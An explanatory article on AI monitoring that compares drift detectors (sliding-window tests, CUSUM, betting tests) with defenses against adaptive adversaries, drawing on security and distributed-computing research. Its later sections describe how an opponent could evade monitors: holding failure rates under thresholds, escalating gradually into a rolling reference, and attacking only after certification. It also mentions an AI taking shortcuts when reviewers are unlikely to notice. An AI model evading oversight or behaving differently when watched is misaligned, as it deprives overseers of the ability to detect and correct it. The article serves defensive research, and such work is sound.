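# Should AI oversight assume worst-case adversaries or random drift by default?

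## What is the difference between guarding against drift and guarding against an adversary?

AI oversight means watching what an AI system receives, writes and does, so that somebody can step in when something goes wrong. The monitor that does the watching may be a person, a program or another AI model, and it can raise an alarm or block a request or action. Some monitors read the questions people put to a chatbot and stop requests for help with, say, building a weapon. Others check the commands that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) is about to run. Every monitor misses some harmful cases and produces some false positives, which are alarms or refusals on something harmless.

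How many errors of each kind a monitor makes depends on the base rate, the share of monitored cases that are harmful. If a service handles a million inputs a day at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise 95 correct alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones.

Anyone building a monitor must also assume something about where harmful cases come from. They may arise by chance as users, software and the world change, or someone may be choosing them based on what the monitor lets through. A monitor can work very well under one assumption and be nearly useless under the other, and its test score may not show which assumption it works under.

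### Chance, drift and opponents

The simplest assumption is that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a fresh random draw from one unchanging source, like rolls of the same die. Machine learning relies heavily on this assumption. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes the classical setup as one where the source of the data stays the same in training, testing and use. A slightly weaker assumption is that cases are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, since each card dealt changes what is left.

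Drift breaks both assumptions. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) defines drift as statistical dependence between a case and the time at which it turned up, so that you can learn something about the case from its date. This happens when a camera lens gets dirty, for example, or when a chatbot's users start asking about a new tax law. Because the definition concerns only the data, a sudden wave of attacks would also satisfy it. The cause also matters for oversight, so it is more useful to define drift narrowly, as a change over time in the source of the data that does not respond to the monitor.

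The adversarial sequence is at the far end. The designer assumes nothing about the cases in it, so an opponent may have chosen every one. Theorists distinguish two kinds of opponent, which *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each move during the game and can base it on what the other side has done so far, which in oversight means how the monitor responded to earlier attempts.

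Past losses can be misleading evidence when an adversary adapts to what the defender does. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes a repeated game in which a player picks an action each round and the adversary sets the losses. The adversary responds only to the player's first action. One particular action brings the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the player does, and any other brings no loss in any round. The usual measure compares the player's losses with those of the best fixed action in the rounds as they occurred. By that measure, a player who opened with the bad action looks faultless, because all actions had the same loss in those rounds, even though a different opening would have avoided the whole loss. Operators who replay last month's logs through a new monitor have the same problem, because the logs record what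 people tried against the old one.

### The dividing test

The difference is whether the process that produces the failures responds to the monitor. Fog obscures a camera's view without adapting to the camera's weaknesses, while a spammer whose messages stop arriving will change the wording.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain why this difference matters in terms of whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Even a devious attack method produces a fixed distribution of inputs if it was chosen without reference to the defender's model, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the method depends on the defender's model, there is no fixed distribution to learn, because retraining the model also changes the attacks. This happened in image recognition, where researchers published ways of detecting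 manipulated images and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then broke many of them.

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful inputs, as measured on a large random sample. If 100 harmful inputs arrive at random from the same source, about 5 will pass, and in roughly 97 out of 100 such batches, between one and nine will. If an adversary instead finds one input that passes and sends it 100 times, all 100 will pass, provided the monitor gives the same answer to the same input. The monitor hasn't changed, so rerunning the original test would still show a 95% catch rate.

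An opponent doesn't need skill to find that one input. Trying harmful inputs at random takes 20 attempts on average, and has about a 95% chance of success within 60. Gilmer and colleagues discuss the crudest version, the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that an ordinary input will fool the model; a patient attacker can keep feeding in samples until one does. Every defense they surveyed was open to this attack, because each reported some errors. They also ran a small experiment on a leading defense for a model that reads handwritten digits. They fooled the model after a median of six tries by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, using no knowledge of the model's internals.

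Lowering the miss rate helps less against an adversary than you might hope. An earlier paper led by Gilmer showed, on an artificial dataset, that an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that was wrong less than once in 100 million cases. Blocking exact repeats is worth doing, but it mostly forces the adversary to reword.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, argues in a passage written as a personal view that what matters in ordinary machine learning is how often errors occur on an i.i.d. test, while in security it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared by many models. Goodfellow adds that it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

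An oblivious adversary doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between drift and an adversary. It chooses all its cases in advance and can't react once the sequence begins, so a defender who learns from the early cases may catch the later ones. But if the adversary studied the monitor beforehand, it chose those cases in response to the monitor. How much it knew at that point then matters more than its inability to change the cases later.

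### Who the opponent might be

"Adversary" is too vague to design for, so security engineers write a threat model, which states who the opponent is, what they know, what they can do and what they want. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether the attacker needs one particular error or can use any error. They also ask whether the attacker can see inside the model or only send it inputs and look at the answers, and how many inputs they can send. Their other questions are whether the input can be anything or must keep some content, as a spam email must keep its advertisement, and whether the attacker and defender face each other repeatedly. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

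AI oversight could face three kinds of adversary. The most familiar is the user who wants help that the system is meant to refuse. Users see the refusal, so they can easily adapt by rewording the request and trying again, or by sharing what they learn with other people.

A third party can also plant text that the AI will read, such as an instruction hidden on a web page that an agent will visit. This is indirect prompt injection, which the OECD's summary of the NIST taxonomy lists among the attacks on generative AI. The attacker may write the text once and never learn how the monitor responded, which is close to the oblivious case unless they can get a copy of the same product and test the text on it first.

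The last candidate is the AI system itself. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes involve no adversary and happen because the world is complicated. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety practices, such as testing, to drastically reduce the risk from mistakes.

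Their line between misalignment and mistakes does not quite match the dividing test, because they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a loan-scoring model with a learned bias against a minority and a chatbot that tends to agree with whatever the user has just said. Neither is reacting to a monitor. Another of their scenarios, an imagined one, does fit the test. A coding system learns to take shortcuts when its human reviewers are unlikely to notice, so better reviewing would change where the shortcuts appear. Which of these patterns real systems show is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems. A designer could sensibly assume the worst about users, something milder about planted text, and something different about the AI.

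### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Engineers dealt with this distinction well before they had chatbots to monitor. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines identify users and authorize payments. A protocol may have only two to five messages, but it is hard to get right because an opponent may control the network and alter messages at will. Anderson and Needham compared this to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", which they called Satan's computer. Murphy's computer is the ordinary kind, where things go wrong without anyone intending it.

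Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes reliable software, which has to keep working despite random errors, from secure software, which has to keep working while someone intelligent tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time, "again and again".

One of Anderson and Needham's cases shows how a design can withstand random faults but fail against an adversary. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work at night while its main computers were busy, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine checked the typed PIN against the strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder found that he could write someone else's account number onto his own card, type his own PIN and withdraw the other person's money. Random damage to the strip would almost never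 have changed the account number to another customer's while leaving the PIN intact. The criminal taught the trick to others, and the bank had to give up offline processing.

Flaws like this can stay hidden for a long time because ordinary use does not trigger them. Anderson and Needham mention one protocol whose fatal bug went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, which Needham helped design, whose flaw went unnoticed for seventeen. They advised being explicit about starting assumptions and goals.

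*Programming Satan's Computer* does not assume that every real attacker is a genius. It reports that surveys of banks and electricity meters found that the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. Guarding against adversaries and guarding against random faults also overlap in practice. In *Curriculum Vitae*, Anderson defines security engineering as building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error or mischance".

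### What lying machines cost

In distributed computing, the study of many machines working as one, the difference can be measured in the number of machines needed. Suppose several computers hold copies of the same records and must agree on each change, although some may be faulty. A machine with a crash fault stops. A machine with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending conflicting information to different machines. In the standard setting, tolerating f crash faults takes 2f+1 machines in total, and tolerating f Byzantine faults takes 3f+1.

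Suppose a system has n machines, up to f of which may be faulty. Since the faulty ones may never answer, the system has to be able to act on n−f replies. Any two groups of n−f machines have at least n−2f members in common, and this overlap stops the two groups from deciding differently. If faulty machines only crash, one shared member is enough because it will report the same thing to both groups, so n−2f must be at least 1 and n at least 2f+1. If faulty machines can send false replies, up to f of the shared members may be doing so, and the overlap must also include at least one machine that is working correctly. Then n−2f must be at least f+1, and n at least 3f+1. Tolerating one fault therefore takes three machines if faulty machines only crash and four if they can send false replies, while tolerating ten takes 21 and 31 respectively.

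The term "Byzantine" for machines that send false messages comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes an army whose generals can talk only by messenger. Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. One lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports being told "retreat". Either the commander is loyal and the other lieutenant is lying, or the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same evidence in both cases, so no rule the lieutenant could follow is right in both. Lamport writes in a note on Pease, Shostak and Lamport's earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, that before that paper people generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

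Working systems pay this price. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) compares Paxos, a well-known protocol that handles crashes with 2f+1 machines, and PBFT, which handles Byzantine faults with 3f+1. There is a cost in time as well: *Revisiting Optimal Resilience of Fast Byzantine Consensus (Extended Version)* (2021) notes that many crash-only protocols reach agreement in two message delays, where most Byzantine ones with the minimum number of machines need at least three. (AI products pay for worst-case protection differently, in false alarms, lost usefulness and computing.)

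Spending on defenses against adversaries also protects against accidental faults. Lamport and colleagues were thinking of malfunctioning components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system, which can happen without anyone intending it. A system that tolerates f adversarial components also tolerates f components that crash or behave randomly, but a system built only to tolerate crashes isn't guaranteed to tolerate adversarial components.

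The 3f+1 minimum depends on the setting. It applies when messages eventually arrive on time, but the machines don't know the time limit or don't know when it will start to hold. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) works out the minimum number of machines for several settings, and in this one it is 3f+1 even if machines sign their messages so that no other machine can forge them. If messages always arrive within a known time limit, signatures let the honest machines reach agreement however many of the others are lying.

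## How does a monitor built for drift work?

A drift monitor compares recent data with a reference sample from a period when its operators were satisfied that the system worked. The operators choose a statistic they can compute from new data as it arrives, such as the share of answers that users report as wrong. They also set a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when the statistic differs from its reference value by more than that amount. The operators can do this without knowing what will go wrong, as long as they choose a statistic that will change when something does.

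The threshold is hard to set because the monitor checks it over and over. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, each rerun on new data adds another chance of one. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that repeating such a test on an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is perfectly stable. This can happen quickly. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied products in which one AI model, the judge, scores another's answers, and tested whether the judge's scores still matched human scores as well as they used to. Rerunning an ordinary 5% test after each new observation gave false alarms on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in another, although nothing had changed.

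### Comparing distributions with a sliding window

The sliding-window Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole spread of recent values with that of the reference values. Suppose a safety classifier, a model that screens prompts, gives each prompt a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). For every possible score, the monitor calculates the share of reference scores at or below it and the same share for the latest 100 scores. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 95% of reference scores but only 70% of recent ones are at or below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.25. Each new score replaces the oldest one in the window.

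Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this monitor on four classifiers and five types of shift, including paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish and known jailbreaks. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The first 100 or 200 scores served as a fixed reference. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the statistic's highest value in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. Using each stream's highest value accounts for repeated checking, but only over streams of about the same length.

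A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the shift began and the monitor stayed quiet on a matching stream with no shift. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of 800 runs, with a mean delay of 39.7 prompts when the window held 100 scores. Every shifted stream set off an alarm at some point, but 106 runs failed because of false alarms before the shift began or on the matching stream.

These figures probably overstate the monitor's performance. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful while the reference prompts were all harmless, and once the shift began, every prompt came from the shifted set. The experiment therefore measured how fast the monitor detects an artificial change in scores, not whether it detects that a classifier has become less accurate. A classifier that correctly gave high scores to a sudden influx of harmful prompts would set off the same alarm.

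The delay also depended on the pairing of classifier and shift, so an operator can't safely rely on a delay measured on a different classifier. Paraphrased prompts took about 28 steps to detect with a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and 86 with Google's larger ShieldGemma. Prompts ending in a string computed to fool a classifier took about 37 steps with the DeBERTa classifier and 28 with ShieldGemma.

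Ordinary variety in the traffic caused more trouble. When Leong fed the DeBERTa monitor harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The KS test reacts to any difference between the two samples, including one caused by a change in who is using the service, so an operator who calibrates on a narrow test set can expect more false alarms after launch.

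### Adding up small changes

A sliding-window monitor uses only the most recent cases. If just a few cases in each window go wrong, every window looks nearly normal, and the monitor may not raise an alarm for a long time. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total instead.

Suppose a system normally fails in 1% of cases and its operators worry about a rise to 3%. They keep a running total, adding 0.98 for each failure and subtracting 0.02 for each success, but never letting it fall below zero. While the failure rate is 1%, the total loses 0.01 per case on average and keeps returning to zero. At 3%, it gains 0.01 per case on average, so an alarm set at 4 sounds after roughly 400 cases. Without the floor at zero, a long good spell would build up a large negative total, which later failures would have to cancel before the total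 could rise toward the alarm level.

Leong compared the two methods in a simulation where only part of the traffic shifted. With 12% of it shifted, CUSUM detected every case, after 88 steps on average, while the KS window detected 55% and took 1,421 steps. CUSUM could also detect a 4% shift, though that took about 930 steps. CUSUM accumulates evidence, so it should be expected to do better on weak, lasting shifts, but the simulation favored the detectors by starting each one at the moment of the change. In two runs of nominally the same experiment on mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one and barely changed in the other. Leong couldn't reconcile the results and doesn't claim that CUSUM can handle such traffic.

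### Betting that something has changed

Testing by betting gets its threshold from a proof, whereas Leong's thresholds came from trial streams. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, case by case, that the failure rate has risen. The bets must be fair, so that the gambler neither gains nor loses on average if nothing has changed. The gambler's wealth measures the evidence for a change, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a set level, say $100.

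In the same system, the normal failure rate is 1% and the suspected rate is 3%. A failure is three times as likely under the suspected rate, so each failure multiplies the wealth by 3. A success is less likely, at 97% instead of 99%, so each success multiplies the wealth by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. At the normal rate, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1, so the bet is fair.

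To see how fast the wealth grows after a real rise to 3%, take logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. The average gain per case is 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99), or about 0.0132. Reaching 100 takes a total of ln 100, about 4.6, so the alarm sounds after about 350 cases at that average rate. Those cases would contain 10 or 11 failures, where 3 or 4 would be normal. The same calculation for other failure rates gives:

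| Real failure rate | Typical course of the wealth | When the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | Halves every 75 cases | At most a 1% chance that it ever does |
| 1.5% | Halves every 190 cases | At most about a 20% chance that it ever does |
| 2% | Doubles every 350 cases | After about 2,300 cases |
| 3% (suspected) | Doubles every 53 cases | After about 350 cases |
| 5% | Doubles every 20 cases | After about 130 cases |

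The 1% in the top row comes from Ville's inequality, a result from 1939. If the bets are fair and the wealth can't go below zero, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose many gamblers each start with $1 and quit on reaching $100. Fair bets can't raise their average wealth above $1, but the average would be above $1 if more than one in a hundred of them finished with $100. The bound holds however long the monitor runs and however often somebody looks at it, a guarantee the repeated ordinary test lacks.

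In Li's experiments, a betting test designed to keep false alarms below 10% raised them on 3% of unchanged streams. Li also tried a close relative of CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on trial streams. It kept false alarms low too, but when the judge was subtly changed by swapping in a different version of the model, it detected the change in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting test. In Leong's comparison, the KS test was faster on average than a betting test with the same reference data, at 27.5 steps against 35.7. Leong's shifts were abrupt and large while Li's was subtle, so both results may well be right.

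The guarantee also depends on knowing the normal rate, which operators usually have to estimate. In a simulation by Leong, a betting test given the true reference average raised false alarms on at most 0.8% of streams, while a test using an average estimated from 500 scores raised them on 1.0% to 4.5%. In the worked example, if the normal rate had been 2% all along, the alarm would sound after about 2,300 cases even though nothing had changed.

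Ville's inequality limits only false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the extreme example of a bet that always returns exactly the stake. This bet is fair, so it satisfies the guarantee, but it will never detect anything. How soon a monitor detects a real change depends on how well the bet matches that change.

### Starting the bet again

A single bet loses money while cases are normal, which makes it slower to detect a later rise. In the example, the wealth is typically down to about 1 cent after 500 normal cases, and a rise to 3% then takes about 700 cases to detect instead of 350.

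The usual remedy is to start a new $1 bet at every case, so that one always begins close to the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to combine the bets. The monitor can add up the wealth from all of them, or it can track the largest single amount, which gives a version of CUSUM.

Restarting weakens the guarantee, because each restart places a new bet with fresh money, and one of those bets will eventually win by chance. With the alarm threshold at 100, the guarantee drops from a 99% chance of never seeing a false alarm to an average wait of at least 100 cases before one, which is too short to be useful to a service with a million users. Raising the threshold to a million lengthens the guaranteed average wait to a million cases, while the time needed to detect a rise to 3% only triples,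 from about 350 cases to about 1,050.

### Choosing what to bet on

Text is harder to bet on than failure rates because it can change in many ways, and a monitor that looks for one of them may miss the rest. Zhou and colleagues let the monitor learn from earlier cases. Before each new case, it estimates when and how the data changed and bets on that estimate. The bet stays fair as long as the monitor fixes it before seeing the new case and compares the result with what normal data would give. Zhou and colleagues estimate the normal result from a separate calibration sample. Their proof holds only in the limit as that sample grows, but in simulations 30 examples were generally enough.

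One of their tests used data from an AI scribe, a system that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor updated the model on February 25, 2026 and gave no details of the change. The researchers examined clinicians' edits to the AI's drafts of 300 rheumatology notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. The monitors that learned what to look for detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed target.

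One version of the monitor had a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the notes, so it could also show what had changed. In one stream, the share of notes in which clinicians had cut unnecessary or redundant material fell from 91% to 68%. This version was slower than one that used numerical summaries of the text, but the hospital's AI team found it more useful.

Many of the rheumatologists said the update had improved the notes. The alarm had correctly detected a change in the data, but nothing had gone wrong. Something can also go wrong without the data changing.

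In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated a model that uses survey answers from technology workers to predict whether they have sought mental health treatment. They gradually weakened the link between saying that mental health interferes with work and seeking treatment, without changing how common each answer about work was. The share of the model's positive predictions that were right fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. KS tests and other checks on the data did not reliably detect the change, because the inputs looked the same. A chatbot's monitor would have a similar problem if a harmless phrase became slang for a drug and people used it as often as before.

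### Few, late and missing labels

To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, a monitor needs labels, meaning the right answers for at least some cases. These usually come from people and cost money. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements a few true labels with many guessed ones. In its experiments, each time step brings one case with a true label and 15 without, and another AI model guesses the missing labels. Comparing guesses with true labels on the labeled cases gives an estimate of the guesses' error, which is used to correct the result. Suppose the guesses put the monitored model's error rate at 4% on the unlabeled cases. On the labeled cases, the guesses give 5% and the true labels give 6%, so the guesses are one point too low and the corrected estimate is 5%.

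The correction works however bad the guesses are, so the cap on false alarms holds whatever model makes the guesses. Poor guesses only slow detection. In a test on a language model answering questions, the questions became harder at step 200 and the average error passed the allowed limit at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for one that used only true labels. That gain is fairly modest. The experiments also allowed, by default, a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

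Zhang and colleagues also track the average error since monitoring began. This works well for detecting a lasting decline, but the average rises slowly if the system has performed well for a long time. If a system runs for 10,000 steps at a 5% error rate and then jumps to 15%, the average won't pass 10% for another 10,000 steps.

Labels can also come late, as when a cardholder disputes a payment weeks afterwards. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, distinguish delay from selection. If the delay is unrelated to the case or the model's decision, the estimate is merely out of date, but if the decision determines which labels arrive, the estimate is biased. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay their loans only if it accepts them. An AI monitor that blocks requests has the same problem, because nobody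 sees what a blocked request would have led to.

Delayed labels also slow recovery. In a medical-imaging experiment in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), delaying labels by 25 steps left detection time unchanged at 20 steps but lengthened recovery from 54 steps to 58. Recovery took longer because the system stayed in its cautious mode until labels confirmed that it was safe to leave.

Checking a random sample of all cases, including blocked ones, avoids the selection problem but finds few harmful cases because they are rare. If a service receives a million inputs a day, 1 in 10,000 of them harmful, and its staff check 1% at random, they will label 10,000 inputs a day and find one harmful input on average. On about 37% of days they will find none. By Prati and de Faria's formula, the chance of having no harmful example falls below 1% after about 4.6 days of traffic, plus any delay in labeling.

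The formula assumes that harmful cases arrive independently. Prati and de Faria also simulated rare cases that came in bursts. More than half of their windows contained none, although the formula predicted that fewer than 1% would. Attacks seem likely to come in bursts, so a sample with no harmful cases is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Without labels, a monitor can estimate a model's performance from the model's own confidence, because a well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. But drift can make the model miscalibrated. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), the estimates then usually overstate performance.

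Another substitute is an AI judge, which can itself drift when its provider updates it. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of 200 answers that people have already scored and has the judge rescore one at every fifth step. A worse product can't affect those old answers, so a change in the judge's scores on them means the judge has changed. When Li made the judge stricter, this method correctly identified the judge as the source in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset. But the method needs enough checks. With 50 answers and a check at every 20th step, the monitor attributed a large simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

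### An opponent who keeps the statistic normal

None of these methods guarantees that a monitor will catch someone who is trying to avoid it. An opponent who knows the statistic and the threshold can keep the statistic from crossing the threshold. In the worked example, an opponent who raised the failure rate from 1% to 1.5% would have at most about a 20% chance of ever setting off the single bet, or about 4% if the bet had already run through 500 normal cases. On a service with a million cases a day, the higher failure rate would mean 5,000 extra failures daily.

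The operators could design the monitor to detect a smaller rise, but an opponent who needs only a few successes barely changes the failure rate. Sending one successful input 100 times changes the failure rate of such a service by a hundredth of a percentage point, and even that change is measured only if somebody recognizes the failures. Leong found that inputs built to fool a classifier can leave its scores looking normal, and a monitor that tracks those scores then usually misses them. An AI system that behaved well throughout the reference period and later misbehaved only where nobody checked would be just as hard to detect this way.

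Measures that reduce a drift monitor's false alarms can also help an opponent. For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which operators keep updating with recent data so that harmless changes don't keep setting off alarms. A patient opponent could exploit this by escalating the attack gradually, so that each month's attacks become part of the reference for the next month.

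## How does a monitor built for an adversary work?

A drift monitor relies on averages over past cases, which stop predicting what comes next once an adversary is reacting to the monitor. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) describe the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating a contest with another player as a problem for one person. Drivers commit it if they treat the chance of a speeding fine as fixed, because the police may patrol more when more people speed.

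To predict an adversary's behavior, an operator would need to know how the adversary would have acted today if the monitor had behaved differently before. *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (2014) notes that most research on games against an adversary had neglected this information because it studied oblivious adversaries, whose actions don't depend on their opponent's past behavior.

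Arora and colleagues proved that if an adversary can react to everything the defender has ever done, no method that learns only from the results of its own choices can guarantee to come close to the best fixed choice. The comparison allows for how the adversary would have reacted to that fixed choice. A guarantee is possible if the adversary reacts only to recent moves. As *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) explains, the defender keeps each choice in place for a block of rounds longer than the adversary's memory and judges it by the whole block, so that the results include the adversary's reaction. An operator could do the same by giving attackers time to respond to a new filter before deciding whether it works. This makes learning slower. The shortfall grows with the number of rounds to the power 2/3 instead of its square root, so over a million rounds it is on the order of 10,000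 instead of 1,000.

Operators rarely know how much an adversary remembers. They have more control over whether they keep watching, whether they can revoke permissions, and whether the adversary can predict the next check.

### Waiting for the certificate

Some cars have had "defeat devices" that made them comply with emissions rules during tests but not on the road. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) works out how much harm the same strategy could do in AI systems.

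In Singh's setting, an evaluator tests an AI system in a series of trials, without looking inside it, and records which ones it fails. Once the results are good enough, the evaluator issues a certificate. After that nobody inspects the system, and later failures can't cancel the certificate. The adversary has some way to make the system fail, such as control over what the system reads, and keeps it after certification. The AI system itself doesn't have to be deceptive.

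The adversary does nothing until it sees the certificate, then attacks on every task. Before certification, every possible set of test results is exactly as likely as it would be with no adversary, so any test will certify this system as often as it certifies an unattacked one. Using secret questions or adapting the test as it runs doesn't help, because the attack hasn't started.

On average, the adversary can then cause at least this many failures beyond those an unattacked system would have had:

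H(v − p)(1 − γ)

- H is the number of uninspected tasks that the certificate permits.
- v is the chance that a task fails when the adversary attacks.
- p is the chance that a task fails without an attack.
- γ is the largest chance the evaluator will accept of not certifying an unattacked system.

Each attacked task adds v − p failures on average. The system can run those tasks only if it receives the certificate, which happens with probability at least 1 − γ. Suppose the certificate permits 1,000 tasks, attacked tasks fail 90% of the time (v), unattacked tasks fail 2% of the time (p), and the evaluator is willing to turn away 5% of unattacked systems (γ). The adversary can then add 1,000 × 0.88 × 0.95 failures, or about 836.

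This doesn't mean the test made a statistical error. Singh's main example is a betting test like those for drift, except that the gambler bets on a low failure rate. Ville's inequality limits the chance of certifying a system that fails too often throughout the trials. This system did not fail too often during the trials, so the guarantee still holds, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the system behaves afterwards.

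### Why more testing doesn't help

A stricter test can require far more trials than the budget allows. In one of Singh's simulated robot scenarios, the reference failure rate was 45% and the budget was 40 trials. Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a rise of one percentage point, certifying at least 95% of systems that fail 45% of the time and at most 0.625% of those that fail 46% of the time. This takes at least 22,942 trials on average. Ruling out larger rises takes fewer trials, about 5,747 for two points and 230 for ten.

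The bound doesn't depend on the number of trials, so it would still apply to an evaluator who could run all 22,942. Extra trials give a more precise estimate of how the system behaves while the adversary waits.

A stricter test lowers the bound only by rejecting more of the sound systems. If the evaluator in the example rejected half of them, the adversary could still add 440 failures. A shorter certificate that permits 100 tasks limits the extra failures to about 84, but an adversary that can recognize each retest and stop causing failures during it could still add about 836 over ten such certificates in a row.

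The evaluator could also try to hide the certificate. Singh tested this with a language model playing the adversary. Before each task, the model saw a hint that read "review" 80% of the time during testing and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, it put the chance that testing had ended at 7% during testing and 74% afterwards. With uninformative hints, the figures were 14% and 49%. The useful hints also led to more security violations (2.07 per eight uninspected tasks, compared with 1.41), although that difference is less certain because some tasks had no usable outcome. An AI system with evaluation awareness might be able to tell that testing had ended without such hints.

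### Tests on simulated robots and bank tasks

Singh tried the waiting strategy in a simulation where language models plan the movements of cooperating robots. A plan counted as a failure if it brought the robots closer than a set distance, even if they would not have touched. The certificate came after three clean trials, and 34 of the 36 usable episodes that followed ended in failure.

Three trials is very few, and the test was designed only to rule out a failure rate of 88%, which Singh doesn't propose as a safety standard. The 34 failures were also the strongest result. When the adversary could change its behavior only every eight episodes instead of every four, 23 of 30 later episodes failed. In the scenario with the 45% reference rate, 14 of 31 later episodes failed, which is no more than the reference rate would produce.

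A second experiment gives better evidence that the attack caused the failures, because it included a matched comparison. An AI agent carried out simulated banking tasks in 48 test runs, each of which ended in a certificate. Singh then continued each run in two versions with the same four tasks, one with the attack and one without, and randomized which version went first at each task. Security violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of 191 without it, where one more task timed out. Counting the timeout as a violation, the attack added 1.98 violations per four tasks (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.29).

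Singh installed the attacks in both experiments. The results show what an adversary with that access could do after certification, but not how common such adversaries are.

### Continued monitoring and revocation

The bound no longer applies if the evaluator keeps watching the system and can stop it. A drift monitor could watch it, but one that bets on a single failure rate tends to miss smaller rises. Singh analyzed a monitor that bets on a failure rate of 50% when the normal rate is 5%. It loses money on average at any failure rate below about 22%, so an adversary who holds the rate at 20% has a good chance of never triggering it.

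Singh's alternative splits the starting dollar equally among many bets, each on a different failure rate above the normal one. Whatever rate the adversary chooses, one of the bets is close to it. The operators stop the system permanently when the combined wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability they will accept.

This monitor has a worst-case guarantee. Let p₀ be the normal failure rate that the operators have set as their reference. On any sequence of tasks, even one chosen by an adversary who can see the combined wealth, the number of failures exceeds p₀ times the number of tasks run by at most

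√(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

For 1,000 tasks, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a normal rate of 2%, the limit is about 106, compared with 836 without monitoring. For 10,000 tasks, it is about 351, compared with 8,360. The limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of tasks, because an adversary who wants to keep going has to attack less and less often.

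The guarantee assumes that the operators see every failure, that the stop is permanent, and that the operators have set the normal failure rate correctly. If they set it at 3% when the true rate is 2%, the adversary can cause another 10 failures per 1,000 tasks without penalty.

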